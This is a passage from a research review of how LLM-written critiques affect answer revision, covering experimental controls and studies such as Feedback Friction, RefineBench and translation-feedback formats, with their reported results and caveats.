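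To decide how much credit a critique deserves for a revision, Kim and colleagues have a judge read the question, first answer, critique and revision together. The judge rates whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether that weakness improved. A vague comment therefore earns little credit if the generator happens to improve something else. The method still relies on an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120B. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored four critiques for each of 200 prompts, the two judges chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, though the two judges may share a bias.

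## How can one tell that the critique caused the improvement?

A second attempt can improve an answer whatever the critique says. Llama 3 8B, for example, gained about seven points on GSM8K when Yang and colleagues asked it the questions again. Had the model also received critiques and gained the same amount, they would have looked useful even if they had added nothing. To measure what a critique contributes, researchers need a control that gives the generator the same chance to improve but leaves out the part of the critique they want to test.

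### The ladder of controls

| Control | What the generator gets | What a better result with the real critique rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Second pass | Its first answer, with no feedback | A second look was enough |
| Generic request | A fixed message asking it to improve the answer | Being told to revise was enough |
| Shuffled critique | A real critique of a different answer | Any detailed criticism would have worked |
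| Form-matched placebo | The same layout and instructions, without the informative content | The structure of the prompt did the work |
| Fresh samples | The question alone, with the same compute budget | New attempts would have done as well |

The two simplest controls are a second pass and a generic request. The second pass accounted for much of the improvement in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and the generic request accounted for much of it in *Vibe Patenting*.

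Even a generic message that the answer is wrong contains useful information. On a yes-or-no question, it reveals the right answer. If a study sends the message only when an answer is wrong, it also prevents right answers from being changed to wrong ones. A study should therefore include the same verdict in both the generic message and the real critique, so that any difference in results comes from the rest of the text.

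A shuffled critique can send the generator after an error that isn't there, so the real critique may do better partly because the shuffled one made answers worse. Comparing both with a second pass that has no feedback shows how much of the difference comes from this harm and how much the real critique helped.

Comparing a critique with fresh sampling tests whether the critique was worth the compute it used, but not whether its content had an effect. A critique can have an effect and still be no better a use of compute than fresh answers, as in Saunders and colleagues' comparison.

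### Real test errors against placebos

Two 2026 studies of small code models used several of these controls together. The feedback was a set of facts about the tests a program had failed, obtained by running the code, so a judge's mistakes could not affect it. However, the results may not apply to critiques written by a judge.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (June 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 combinations of model and programming task for which eight earlier attempts had all failed. In each condition, the model could write four new programs, and a task counted as solved if at least one passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

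| What the model received | Tasks solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The task alone (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| Its failed code and facts about the failed tests | 26 |
| Its failed code and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed code | 8 |

The facts clearly beat the placebo, which had the same template and number of bullet points, and this is evidence that their content mattered. Yet the model did equally well with fresh samples, generated without its failed code or the facts. Showing it the failed code cut the number of solved tasks from 26 to 8, and adding the facts brought the number back to 26. The feedback would therefore have seemed to work if the placebo had been the only control, and to add nothing if fresh samples had been.

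Neither result is certain. The advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample. The two methods solved so few tasks that their equal totals don't prove they are equally good. The comparison also matched only the number of programs written, although prompts that contain code and feedback are longer and take more compute to process.

A month later, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reported a preregistered test, whose hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the main run. The test used Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 40 tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. Each condition again allowed four programs per task, but this time a program only had to pass the visible tests.

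One experiment put the error information in the prompt, using a controller that learned during the run which kind of repair to request. It had three controls:

- a placebo with the same task and layout but an empty block where the errors would be
- errors taken from a different task
- a baseline version of the controller that did not learn during the run

The other experiment put the information into the model's weights by fine-tuning a small add-on, called an adapter, on 1,964 examples of failed code and its errors. The controls were the model with no adapter and the model with an adapter trained on the same errors matched to the wrong tasks.

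| Real errors compared with | Solved only with real errors | Solved only with the control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: empty placebo | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Prompt: another task's errors | 4 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Prompt: baseline controller | 5 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Weights: mismatched errors | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Weights: no adapter | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

None of the five planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In the prompt experiment, the model solved 10 tasks with the real errors, 12 with the empty placebo, 8 with the other task's errors and 7 in the baseline. In the weights experiment, it solved 8 tasks with the real errors, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the mismatched errors. Results on the hidden tests might have differed, but İşcan had planned to run those tests only if the first results were positive.

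The pilot for this study also shows how a badly made placebo can mislead. The first placebo left out the programming task along with the errors, so the model could not have solved anything with it, and real feedback would easily have outperformed it. İşcan corrected this before the main run, but the new placebo still did not exactly match the real feedback in length or vocabulary.

### Relevant, irrelevant and generic critiques in training

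The content of the critiques did make a difference in one training experiment. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model to produce a teacher model's corrected answer. The student received the problem, its own first answer and the teacher's critique during training, but only the problem at test time.

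The researchers built three training sets that differed only in their critiques, to isolate their effect. Each had the same first and corrected answers to the same roughly 10,000 problems. The first set had the original critiques, which identified the student's errors. The second had real critiques of unrelated problems. The third used the same message for every problem, saying the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected solution. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

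| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |

Relevant critiques gave the best results on MATH-500 and the two sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24. On GSM8K the three versions were practically equal. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain that the student had little room to improve there because it already scored 85.3% before this training.

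The measured benefit of relevant critiques depends on the control. On AMC23, the student trained on relevant critiques scored 13.4 points higher than the one trained on irrelevant (shuffled) critiques, but only 5.0 points higher than the one trained on generic critiques. Most of the larger gap therefore reflects how poorly the student did after training on irrelevant critiques.

The largest differences also come from the smallest tests. The lead over generic critiques amounts to two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and little more than one of the 30 on AIME24. The lead on MATH-500 is only 1.5 points, but that test has 500 problems. The ordering is the same on all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

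These results concern what a model learns from critiques, so they don't show that a generator revises better when it reads a relevant critique at run time. Training can also pick up a weak signal spread over thousands of examples, whereas a revision has only one critique to work from.

### Experts' comments against experts' votes

Another way to test whether the words of a critique matter is to remove them and keep only the verdict. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) did something close to this with human critics in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*. In the study, 411 finance professionals compared three model-written answers to each of 520 business questions, voted for the best one, and commented on what they liked and what would improve it.

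A language model then revised answers in two ways. In one, it received the main points of the experts' comments and checked whether the answer already covered them. In the other, it saw the winning answer beside the losing ones and had to infer what made the winner better. Another 100 professionals rated the results for 50 of the questions, without knowing which version was which.

Both kinds of revision scored significantly higher than the experts' favourite original answers. The professionals rated the two kinds of revision similarly overall, but those based on comments added more knowledge of the field, while those based on votes were better at removing irrelevant material.

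The comments may have been useful despite the similar ratings. The vote condition replaced the experts' reasons with ones the model inferred, but it also showed the model the losing answers, which could have supplied useful material. The comments were also thin, with suggestions for improvement averaging 12 words and nearly a third of them blank or no longer than five words. Ling and colleagues didn't test revision without comments or votes, so an unaided second pass might have produced much of the gain in both conditions.

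### An audit against a search with no critic

A control with no critic can also reveal harm. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited language models that guide a search for machine-learning pipelines, which are combinations of model type, data transformations and settings. Each dataset had 96 possible pipelines. In each of eight rounds, the language model saw the scores of the pipelines tried so far, assessed them and named the next one to try. The search kept the best pipeline. The control also ran for eight rounds but picked pipelines at random.

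The audit measured the final pipeline by AUC (area under the curve). When a classifier separates two groups, such as borrowers who will and won't repay a loan, AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search ended up worse than random on seven of the eight datasets, typically by about 0.03 AUC. On the worst dataset, Adult, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68, a loss of 0.245. Failure to follow the required format can't explain that loss, because the model named a valid pipeline in all 64 rounds.

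Du and colleagues then tested other models on six of the datasets (four for the smallest model).

| Critic | Largest loss of AUC on any dataset |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.245 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.012 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.001 |

Stronger critics did much less harm, but model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The newer Ministral 8B did far better than Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.3 70B still did worse than random search on five of the six datasets. The researchers chose these datasets partly because of the Llama 8B critic's results on them, which may exaggerate that critic's disadvantage.

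The setting also left little room for a critic to help, since a search that always picked the best remaining pipeline would have beaten random search by less than 0.01. When the researchers gave the Llama 8B critic 250 pipelines and 20 rounds on three datasets, the harm almost disappeared. The same critic was harmless or slightly helpful in tests on credit scoring, text classification, forecasting and document retrieval.

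### Why errors in one direction cost more

The search keeps its best result, so a bad pick wastes only one round. If a critic's errors are random, its picks are as good as the control's random picks. Errors that all lead to the same poor pipelines do more harm, because they use up rounds in which random search might have found a good one.

Suppose one pipeline in five is good and, for simplicity, that the search can repeat a pick, although in fact it never does. Eight random picks find at least one good pipeline 83% of the time. If a critic leads the search to pick bad pipelines in four of the eight rounds, and the other four picks are random, the chance falls to 59%.

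Du and colleagues express this in a simple model. In each round, the critic has a probability *q* of choosing well, which means picking the best of *m* random pipelines. It has a probability *β* of wasting the round, and otherwise it picks at random. A good choice is worth *m* random picks and a wasted round is worth none, so the average round is worth:

*qm* + (1 − *q* − *β*) = 1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β* random picks

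The critic can beat random search only if a round is worth more than one random pick on average, which requires *q*(*m* − 1) > *β*. But meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. With *q* = 0.3, *m* = 3 and *β* = 0.3, a round is worth 1.3 random picks on average. Yet if half of all pipelines are good, the critic finds a good one in 46% of rounds, while a random pick is good 50% of the time. Looking at several pipelines in one round adds little when a single pick would probably have succeeded.

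An experiment with deliberate errors supports the argument. The researchers took a search strategy that worked well and replaced all of its picks. Random picks lowered AUC by at most 0.005 on any of nine datasets, while always picking the worst remaining pipeline lowered it by between 0.019 and 0.093.

This tolerance of random errors depends on a reliable score for every attempt. If a revision loop simply returns its latest answer, random errors can also spoil that answer.

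The audit doesn't isolate the critique's effect, because a single model call produced both the critique and the choice of the next pipeline. The model might have chosen just as badly without writing a critique. In one run on Adult, it praised the same strong type of pipeline in every round but proposed mostly worse ones. The audit's "random feedback" condition was a second random search, so it couldn't serve as a placebo. Testing the critique's effect would require the same model to choose pipelines with no critique or with an uninformative one.

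### What a null result against a placebo shows

A null result means that the data gave no good reason to credit the content of the feedback. In İşcan's July experiment, 10 tasks were solved with error information, 7 at baseline and 12 with an empty placebo. The placebo result leaves little support for the idea that the error information helped, which a reader might have concluded from the baseline comparison alone.

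However, a null result is not evidence that the content has no effect, especially in a small study. Only tasks solved under one condition but not the other help distinguish the two, and the comparison with the empty placebo had six of those. All six would have had to favor the real errors to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. In the comparison with mismatched training errors, only four tasks differed, and even if all four had favored the real errors, p would have been 0.06.

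If real content wins two out of every three tasks on which the conditions differ, a study would need about 60 such tasks to have a good chance of detecting the advantage. If the conditions differed as often as they did in the July experiment, the study would need about 400 tasks in total, ten times as many as that experiment used.

To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. İşcan did not run such a test and says so. Du and colleagues came closer when they tested a filter that ignores the critic after a poor suggestion. Across eight datasets, the average difference between the filtered search and random search had a 95% confidence interval from −0.0014 to +0.0007 AUC. This interval excludes an average loss of 0.002 AUC, but it does not exclude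 a larger loss on a single dataset.

A tie with a placebo also doesn't show that the form of the feedback helped. The generator solved five more tasks with İşcan's placebo than in the baseline, but this comparison was not planned. A tie doesn't show where the process failed, either. The feedback may have lacked what the generator needed, or the generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, may have been unable to use it. Telling these apart requires giving it feedback known to be correct and sufficient, and checking whether the generator acts on that feedback.

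## Does the generator use correct feedback when it gets it?

Generators use correct feedback much of the time, but they still get some questions wrong after repeated correction, even when the critic can see the answer key. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from such a critic after every failure. All five models levelled off below the accuracy the researchers thought the feedback should have allowed. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to the generators, though their figures are also consistent with other explanations.

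### Ten attempts with a critic that knows the answer

After each wrong answer, the critic receives the question, all the attempts so far, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. It explains which steps went wrong or how to reach the correct answer, without revealing that answer. The generator then receives all its earlier attempts and feedback, and answers again. It revises only wrong answers, so accuracy cannot fall, and the results depend only on *u*, the share of flagged wrong answers that revision corrects.

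Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback:

- a bare message that the answer is wrong
- an explanation by the generator itself, written with the correct answer in view
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, also with the correct answer in view

A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The nine tasks were two maths sets (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia sets (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and in base 16. The generators were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. All date from April 2025 or earlier.

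Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, the best models finished 15 to 25 points below their target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model scored above 20% on multiplication in base 16.

In one failure, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, but Scout answered 1/4 because it took the region to be a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the region is bounded by slanting lines, the perpendicular bisectors of the segments from the centre to each corner. When the researchers asked whether its understanding had changed, Scout replied that it had and described the bisectors correctly. On its next attempt, it called the region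 a square and answered 1/4 again.

### How the target is set

The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback it gets. Jiang and colleagues print no formula for it. They refer readers to their classification of the errors that remained after the last attempt, and they note that poor feedback lowers the target. The likeliest reading is:

target accuracy = final accuracy + share of questions left unsolved through resistance

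Here, resistance means that the generator failed despite good feedback. Suppose a model leaves 100 of 1,000 questions unsolved, and the classification attributes 63 to resistance, 31 to poor feedback and 6 to other causes. Final accuracy is 90%, which is 6.3 points below the target of 96.3%.

If the target works that way, a model falls below it exactly when some of the model's errors are classified as resistance. The shortfall is then not independent evidence that resistance exists, and both headline findings depend heavily on how accurately the errors were classified.

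OpenAI's o4-mini did the sorting, for the two Claude models on four of the tasks.

| Task | Generator | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7, thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7, thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
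| GPQA | Claude 3.7, thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7, thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most extreme percentages are based on very few errors. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to eight problems. The 85.7% to 14.3% split on GPQA matches six errors to one.

Two people also labelled a sample of errors, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time. This supports o4-mini's sorting more than it supports the categories themselves. o4-mini was instructed to count feedback as wrong if it was too vague to help, yet the example of resistance that Jiang and colleagues print looks like vague feedback. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Scout chose wheat, and kept that answer after GPT-4.1 mini suggested reviewing the historical timeline to pinpoint the crop that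 was "first targeted for increasing yields". The feedback never plainly ruled out wheat, which is a defensible answer anyway, given the role of Norman Borlaug's wheat varieties.

"Resistance" is also a loaded term, because the category includes cases where a generator understands a correction but can't carry out the step it calls for. The base 16 multiplication task is a likely example. The feedback masked only the final sum and left the partial products visible, but models still failed, perhaps because they add badly in base 16.

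### Detailed feedback still fixed most errors

With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. That left 7 of the 198 questions unsolved instead of 28. On AIME, detailed feedback raised its score by 26.7 points to 73.3%, which is 22 problems solved instead of 14. The model got the same verdict and the same number of attempts in both conditions, so the gain must come from the rest of the feedback. Some of that text may have revealed much of the solution, because the critic had full solutions for both tests and the filter hid only the final answer.

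Llama 3.3 made large gains with feedback even on questions it usually got wrong. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right without feedback. It got 58 GPQA questions right at most 10% of the time, but eventually solved 81% of them with feedback. The corresponding figures were 75% on TriviaQA, 73% on ordinary multiplication and 70% on MMLU Pro. Having ten attempts inflates the scores on GPQA and MMLU Pro, where the model can work through the multiple-choice options, but TriviaQA and multiplication have no options to try.

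The multiple-choice format also provides the clearest evidence that generators sometimes ignore correct feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a generator that avoided those already marked wrong would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Being told only that an answer is wrong should therefore be enough for a perfect score, but Maverick scored 85.9%, leaving 28 questions unsolved. Jiang and colleagues observed the same behaviour more widely, with models repeatedly returning to one or two options that feedback had ruled out. Identifying this failure doesn't require a model, and missing knowledge can't explain it, because elimination requires none. A few of the 28 questions may have had unreadable answers. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning each time, which could have led the model back to the same choice, but repeating a rejected option would still be a poor use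 of the feedback.

### Why do models repeat rejected answers?

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for most of them.

One possible explanation is that models rely on what they learned in training, rather than on the feedback, when a question is about a well-known subject. To test this, the researchers used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known the people and things in PopQA's questions were. Page views showed no consistent relationship with accuracy after feedback.

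Complexity didn't explain the pattern either. Scout started at 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit, but it improved more on the six-digit problems. Unusually hard or faulty questions can't account for much of the pattern, because the models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models left unsolved, all three failed on only two. On five-digit multiplication, all three failed on one problem out of 141.

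The findings on confidence depended on how it was measured. An analysis based on average token probability in the first answer found that confidence did not predict how much a model would improve, and an early version of the abstract listed overconfidence among the causes ruled out. In the abstract published at NeurIPS, Jiang and colleagues instead measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is low when repeated samples of an answer agree in meaning, and found that confident answers did resist correction. The two measures can easily give different results because, in a long worked solution, average probability largely reflects how predictable the wording is, while semantic entropy reflects whether the model keeps arriving at the same answer.

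That fits the results the researchers got when they forced the two Llama 4 models to try new answers. Making the output more random with each attempt hardly helped, because the models gave more varied answers but seldom the right one. The researchers then had the model write 25 answers per attempt and discarded any that matched an earlier wrong answer. This worked better, although accuracy still fell short of the target. So part of the problem is that the models repeat their answers, which a system can correct without improving the critique.

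### When feedback lists what is missing

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds a different bottleneck. The benchmark contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including maths, law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For example, one task is to write an essay explaining hate crimes using ideas from several set passages. Its checklist covers whether the essay identifies the central phenomenon and uses the ideas from each passage. GPT-4.1 marks every answer against the checklist.

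The study gave 34 models up to five turns under two conditions. In guided refinement, the generator was told which checklist items its last answer had failed. In self-refinement, it received no feedback and had to find the faults in its answer itself or decide to stop.

Self-refinement improved scores on RefineBench very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and GPT-5 scored 29.1%, so both had plenty of room to improve, but Gemini gained only 1.8 points over the five turns. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, and commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 2.6. The result depends partly on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME problems without help but gained just 0.8 points on RefineBench, and a few models, including Claude Opus 4.1, improved noticeably on law questions.

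With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 18.7% to 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. Most commercial models and most open models with at least 70 billion parameters also ended above 90%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points.

According to Lee and colleagues, large models have difficulty working out what needs fixing, but they act on that information when something else supplies it. Earlier results from Saunders and colleagues' models and from Tyen and colleagues' experiments on error location suggested the same.

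RefineBench's results differ less from Feedback Friction's than they seem to, because the two kinds of feedback leave the generator with different work. A checklist item names something the answer lacks, and the generator can often satisfy it by adding a paragraph. The critic in Feedback Friction hid the final answer, so the generator still had to derive it. RefineBench also uses the same checklist and the same model, GPT-4.1, to write the feedback and to grade the revision, so a model can score higher by addressing the listed points even if the essay gets no better in other ways. Experts with doctorates approved 96% of the checklist items they reviewed, which supports the criteria but is little evidence of the revised essays' quality. When the reference answer is a single fact or number, a checklist drawn from it may also reveal much of the answer.

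RefineBench is better evidence of how well generators follow instructions than of how well they solve problems with advice. Judges' critiques call for both. A judge's comment that an essay paragraph needs a source resembles a checklist item, but if the judge comments that step 4 of a maths solution is invalid, the generator still has to find a valid step.

### Planted errors and one-line corrections

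Planting errors in an answer removes much of the doubt about whether feedback on them is correct. In their September 2026 study, which also showed that judges overlook real improvements, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took o3's answers to 500 hard prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each in four ways: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, and inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Because Gemini 3 Flash had introduced the errors, it could also write short corrections, in the style of an impatient user.

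The corrections came in three strengths. The strongest included instructions for fixing the error, the middle one identified the problem without the fix, and the weakest indicated only that the answer was wrong. The table shows the share of answers in which the revision fixed the planted error.

| Generator | No feedback | "Wrong" | What the problem is | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
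| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The two middle columns come from a smaller sample of 400 answers. Some figures also vary within the paper, though the order stays the same. The main text gives Qwen 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, and an appendix gives Gemini lower rates for the two weaker corrections.

Telling Qwen what the problem was raised its repair rate by about 17 points, and telling it the solution added another 15. A critique that identifies an error without explaining the correction therefore gave this small model only about half the possible benefit. Gemini needed less help because it repaired most of the errors without feedback.

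The kind of error probably explains why this unaided rate is so high when strong models barely improved without guidance in RefineBench. A planted error is a small flaw in another model's otherwise good answer, and it often contradicts the text around it. In RefineBench, models have to fix faults in their own answers, which they have already failed to avoid once.

The last column comes close to measuring uptake, which is whether the generator makes the change requested in a critique. The feedback states the known fix in a sentence or two, and making it rarely takes much skill. Even so, Qwen left 19% of the errors unrepaired, and Gemini left 4%. These figures are probably upper limits on how often the models failed to make the requested change, because the LLM judge that checked the repairs could also fail a revision for introducing a new mistake. A few of the answers also may not have been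 properly damaged, since annotators confirmed 92% of those they checked.

Feedback from real users, taken from recorded conversations, also raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures deserve less weight than the planted-error results because the judge's agreement with a human annotator fell from a kappa of 0.81 on the planted errors to 0.24 on the real conversations (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many real comments also contain too little detail for anyone to verify the fix.

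### "Wrong", the right answer, or an explanation

A small model can gain almost nothing from one kind of correct feedback and a great deal from another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2026, first released in June 2025). Before introducing their training method, Critique-GRPO, they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had already trained by trial and error on maths and science problems. The model still failed 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. They gave it three kinds of critique on those questions and had it revise its answers.

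| Critique | Revisions that succeeded | Questions fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, and the right answer is given | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step evaluation by a model | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The generator was the same in all three rows, so the failures in the first two can't be due to a general inability to revise. With step-by-step critiques, it corrected its answers to over half the questions, even though only 60% of those critiques counted as valid. The step-by-step critiques may have included corrected working as well as criticism, in which case some of the gain came from copying.

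The second row is odd because a generator that has just read that the answer is 7/25 could simply write 7/25. During training, Zhang and colleagues can check solutions by comparing only the final answer with the key. If they did the same here, then in 98% of its revisions the model failed to copy an answer it had been given. That would be a more basic failure to use feedback than any in Feedback Friction, though this model is older and much smaller and had not been trained as a chat assistant. If they also required valid reasoning, the result shows only that knowing the final answer didn't help the model work out a valid solution.

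Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why explanations help so much. Suppose a solution has *L* steps and each step has *n* possible versions. A generator that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try about *n*^*L* combinations. If the critique identifies the first wrong step, the generator can correct one step at a time, in at most about *nL* attempts. If the critique also supplies the correct version of that step, about *L* attempts are enough. With five steps and ten versions of each, the three totals are 100,000, 50 and 5.

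The argument assumes that the generator keeps the correct steps and never repeats one that the critique has rejected. Maverick violates the second assumption on GPQA, where it repeats rejected choices. Following corrections matters more as critiques get more precise, because a generator that follows only half of them needs about ten attempts in the last case instead of five.

### Poor critique or poor uptake?

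A wrong answer can survive a critique for at least three reasons: the critique was wrong or too vague, the generator didn't follow it, or the generator tried to follow it but lacked the skill. Feedback Friction uses o4-mini to help separate the first reason from the other two, but it groups those two together as resistance. Only two of the results above isolate the second reason reasonably well: the planted errors with the fix supplied, and the multiple-choice questions that a model could have solved by elimination. In both cases, the generator had correct feedback and an easy way to act on it.

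Both studies confirm that generators sometimes disregard correct feedback, but they report different rates, and the age of the models doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest generator in these studies, made all but about 4% of the stated repairs. But it was following a single explicit instruction to correct another model's text, whereas Maverick had to abandon its own conclusion. A direct update of *Feedback Friction* would give Gemini 3 Flash or a later model the same masked feedback on its own errors. The differences between generators in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* suggest that results for one model won't necessarily apply to others.

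Stronger evidence suggests that the generator does not cause most failures. When only the feedback changed, Zhang and colleagues' model went from answering 7% of its hardest questions correctly to 55%, and most large models in RefineBench went from barely improving to scoring above 90%.

Jiang and colleagues' table of errors also shows how easily critiques go wrong, even when the critic has the correct answer. On AIME and GPQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had complete solutions, o4-mini attributed at most 14% of the remaining errors to poor feedback. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where it had only the final answers, the share was 25% to 31%. One question concerned a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments before a fire. The correct theory was that the insurer had an independent duty to pay, but GPT-4.1 mini, with that answer in its prompt, still steered the generator towards the view that the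 duty depended on the payments. An ordinary judge has neither the solution nor the answer, so poor critiques probably account for a larger share of failed revisions in practice than in any of these experiments.

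## Do the wording of a critique and the choice of generator matter?

Two critiques that identify the same fault and recommend the same change can still lead to different revisions. *Feedback as an Interface*, released in October 2026, tested this on translations by varying how the feedback presented the judge's score, main issue and recommendation without changing their content.

### The same feedback, short and long

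The researchers collected 1,000 English and 1,000 German sentences from parliamentary records. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated the English sentences into German, Spanish and Chinese, and the German sentences into English, Spanish and Chinese. Each model also judged the translations of all seven, including its own, without seeing a reference translation. The translating model then received the judge's comments and either revised its translation or left it unchanged.

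In one German-to-English example, the source compared heart disease with all other causes of death combined, but the translation said "more than any other single factor". The translation also garbled the source's statement that almost everyone can prevent the disease. The judge gave the translation 75 out of 100. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rewrote the judge's comments in several ways. The short version gave the score, named the two meanings that the translation missed and recommended revising those phrases. The long version made the same points and also described what the translation got right, explained each error and justified the score.

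The quality scores come from *xCOMET*, a model that Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained on human ratings to score translations from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. Its first two rows cover all the translations, and the last two cover a subset of 29,400 comments.

| Translations | Mean xCOMET score |
|---|---|
| First translations | 83.46 |
| After the judges' original comments | 82.13 |
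| After the short versions | 83.30 |
| After the long versions | 80.67 |

Short feedback beat long feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and direction, but the average score with short feedback was still slightly below that of the first translations. Asking the models to revise with no feedback raised scores by 0.39 points on 2,700 examples (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.70).

The original comments lowered the average score of six of the seven translators. They did the most harm in English-to-Spanish translation, where scores started high and fell by 5.0 points, but they raised German-to-Chinese scores, which started low, by 3.3 points. The judges' prompt may explain some of the harm, because the judges were asked only for a score and the comments were whatever explanation they added unprompted.

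### Is brevity the reason?

The advantage of short feedback over long held up in two checks. Short feedback also did better on a different learned metric, MetricX-24, across 1,008 examples. It led by 68.42 to 67.27 when the researchers asked the judges to write short or long feedback themselves, with no rewriting. That test used a different mix of models and directions, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

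It is less clear that shortening a judge's existing comments would help. Rewriting them almost word for word lowered scores by 1.87 points, so the rewriting itself did harm. This may be why the long versions did worse than the originals. In a smaller test with three translators and two directions, one round of revision led to a score of 79.4 with short feedback and 81.9 with the original comments. Other rewrites did as well as the short ones. Feedback arranged under labels scored 83.69 and feedback in a single paragraph 83.43. However, the labelled version in the heart disease example was also shorter than the original comment.

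The study didn't compare the content of the short and long versions at equal length, so it can't show whether the long versions did worse because of their length or their content. Within each version, the length of a comment had almost no relationship with the quality of the revision, which is evidence against length alone being the cause. The researchers suggest that extra detail may draw the translator's attention to more things to change, or that short comments resemble the direct instructions that models learn to follow in training.

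LLM judges checked 84 rewrites of all kinds and rated 70 as fully preserving the original judgment. No human translators rated the revisions, and the study included no frontier models.

In other tasks, more detail helps. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote database queries and corrected them using feedback. With feedback that located each fault, it answered 65.2% of the questions correctly on BIRD and 93.8% on Spider, two standard tests. With coarser feedback, it reached 61.0% and 90.7%. The detailed feedback also led to more rounds of correction on Spider (an average of 3.1, against 2.3), which may account for some of the gain.

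*GraphInstruct* (2026) found smaller benefits from detail when GPT-4o mini generated graphs (networks of points and links) that had to satisfy constraints.

| Feedback | Quality of the graphs |
|---|---|
| None (the model simply retries) | 0.749 |
| Pass or fail | 0.795 |
| The kind of constraint that failed | 0.802 |
| Each failed constraint, with the expected and actual values | 0.810 |

Three quarters of the improvement came from the verdict alone.

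These results are compatible with the translation study because the extra detail differed in kind. In the SQL and graph tasks, it showed where the fault was. In the heart disease example, the short version already identified both errors, and the long one added praise and explanation. A critique should probably locate the error precisely and leave out the rest, but no experiment here varied the two kinds of detail separately.

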